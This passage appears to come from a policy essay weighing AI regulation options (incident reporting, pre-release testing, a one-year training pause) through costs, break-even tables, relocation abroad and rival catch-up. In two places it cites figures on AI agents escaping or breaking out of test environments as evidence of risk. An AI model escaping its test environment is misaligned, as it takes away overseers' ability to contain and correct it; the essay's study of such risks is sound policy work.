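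The weakest assumption in this assessment is the time needed to halve the risk. Nobody has measured it, and if a year of safety research produced nothing useful, the country would fall a year behind without becoming any safer.

### Could development move abroad?

A rule that drives developers to another country may reduce the risk they create by less than expected, or even increase it. The net effect is roughly:

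share of risk removed = (share that stays × reduction from the rule) − (share that moves × increase in risk abroad)

We assume that development abroad is 50% riskier because nobody there requires testing. A testing rule that would remove 6% of the risk if all development stayed would remove only 3.2% if 5% of it moved abroad, and none if about 11% did. The reporting rule, which would remove only 1%, would increase the total risk if 2% moved abroad.

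The least burdensome rules give developers the least reason to leave. No frontier developer would move its researchers abroad to avoid a reporting cost of less than $1 million a year. A month's delay might matter more, particularly if foreign competitors could release their models immediately. A year's pause would be a strong reason to move, since a developer that stayed would have to stop its most important work.

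The government can remove most of the incentive to move abroad by applying the rule to every frontier model sold in the United States, wherever the company trained it. A developer would then gain nothing by moving unless it also gave up its American customers. This works well for a testing rule but less well for a pause on training, because training in a foreign data centre is harder to observe. It also doesn't help with downloadable models, which Americans could get from abroad without buying them.

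Rivals could also catch up without any American company moving abroad. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project judges the leading country to be four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. If the United States alone paused for a year, it would therefore lose its whole lead. If the rival then took the lead with weaker safeguards, Americans would face much of the same risk with less influence over it. A month of testing before release has a smaller effect, because the developer still has the model and can keep working on the next one.

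A pause agreed with China is therefore a different policy from a pause by the US alone, and an assessment should give it a separate row. The agreement would preserve the lead and prevent more harm, but somebody would have to verify it. Gan's model limits how late each advance may arrive and leaves out the rival's decisions, so it can't show whether an agreement would hold.

Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, sets out OpenAI's case for mandatory federal safety requirements on the few companies developing the most capable models. Lehane warns against a law that would drive innovation overseas or entrench established companies. OpenAI would benefit from rules it can easily afford, so its support is weak evidence that they would be cheap for everyone. Its support is better evidence that this kind of rule would not make OpenAI move overseas.

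### Learning, reversibility and who pays

The reporting rule could also help the government decide whether to adopt the testing rule, a benefit that the other sums leave out. If the annual risk of a $10 trillion disaster is equally likely to be 0.5% or 3%, testing that removes 6% of the risk would prevent expected losses of $3 billion a year in the low-risk case and $18 billion in the high-risk case. Testing costs $8.8 billion a year, so the country would either lose a net $5.8 billion a year or gain $9.2 billion.

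Without further information, a government would adopt the rule, for an average gain of $1.7 billion. If it learned which case was true, it could avoid the $5.8 billion loss, which has a 50% chance of happening, so the information is worth $2.9 billion a year. Even if reporting had only a one-in-ten chance of providing that information, that chance alone would be worth about $0.3 billion, three times the cost of the reporting rule.

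Real reports, such as figures on agents escaping from test environments, would be less conclusive. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) makes the broader case for this kind of evidence, recommending whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and reporting of harm after release because so much information about frontier models stays inside companies. It also says governments should be able to update the thresholds that determine which developers a rule covers.

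Testing would also produce evidence. During a pause, researchers would learn least about how people use new models, because there would be no new ones. A pause is most valuable if they can use existing models to study the dangers of the next generation.

The reporting rule is also the easiest to undo. Congress could repeal it with little loss to companies, although any leaked confidential information would stay exposed. Repealing the testing rule would end the month's delay, but the laboratories would already have spent money on staff and equipment. A pause could break up research teams and erase a lead, and lifting it would not automatically restore either. Gibson and Tang recommend treating AI regulation as an investment that the government can delay, expand, revise or abandon. Under this approach, the testing rule could start with hacking and biological weapons, and let a developer release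 its model if the laboratory missed its deadline without finding a problem.

Developers pay for reports, but users bear most of the cost of delay. If 115 million Americans shared the $8.3 billion equally, each would lose about $72 a year. The average is misleading because a patient waiting for a better diagnostic tool might lose far more than someone who uses a chatbot to plan holidays. The reduction in risk benefits everyone, including people who never use AI.

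A $33 million testing bill could also protect established companies by keeping start-ups out. Critics cited by Fudenberg and Koh have this worry about government intervention in general. Covering only the most capable models would help existing start-ups, but not one about to reach the frontier. The government could pay for a new entrant's first test, at a cost that would barely affect the total.

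### Which rules pass?

The table shows, for each rule, how likely a disaster over ten years would have to be without the rule for it to break even. Benefits and losses rise together, as on the diagonal of the earlier table.

| Rule | Modest AI | Middle case | Powerful AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting, removing 1% of the risk | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Testing with a week's delay, removing 6% | 14% | 4% | 3% |
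| Testing with a month's delay, removing 6% | 31% | 14% | 13% |
| Year's pause, removing half, if developers catch up in three years | 8% | 4% | 4% |
| Year's pause, removing half, if AI stays a year behind | 38% | 19% | 19% |
| Year's pause, removing a tenth, if AI stays a year behind | Never | 95% | 95% |

The reporting rule passes under most assumptions. The exception is the modest case, where a 10% chance of a $1 trillion disaster seems high. But the rule would also pay for itself in that case by preventing $0.1 billion a year of ordinary damage. The information the rule provides gives it a good chance of being worth its cost even to someone who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely.

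Mandatory testing with a month's delay is a closer decision. In the middle case, it is justified only if the chance of a $10 trillion disaster over the decade is at least about 14%. Some people in the field think the risk is higher, and many economists would think it far lower. Reducing the delay to a week lowers that threshold to 4%, making the rule much easier to defend. A government could bring the delay closer to a week by having laboratories test early versions of a model during training, as long as they check the final version too. The case for testing is also stronger if new models account for only part of AI's growth, and weaker if the tests catch fewer dangerous models than assumed.

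Whether the pause passes depends on contested assumptions almost everywhere. If recovery is fast and safety research is productive, the pause passes at a lower risk of disaster than a month of testing before every release does. If the lag lasts and the research is unproductive, the pause would fail even for someone who considered a disaster likely. The table also assumes that no rival takes the lead during the pause, which is hard to believe if one country pauses for a year.

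For now, an analyst could recommend adopting the reporting rule along with a short, targeted testing rule, and preparing for a pause without starting one. Preparation would include developing ways to verify where companies use their computing power, holding talks with China, and studying how quickly safety work reduces risk. The argument for a pause devoted to safety work would become much stronger if developers could show, for example, that six months of such work had cut the rate at which agents broke out of their test environments by 90%, and that the improvement carried over to the next generation of models.
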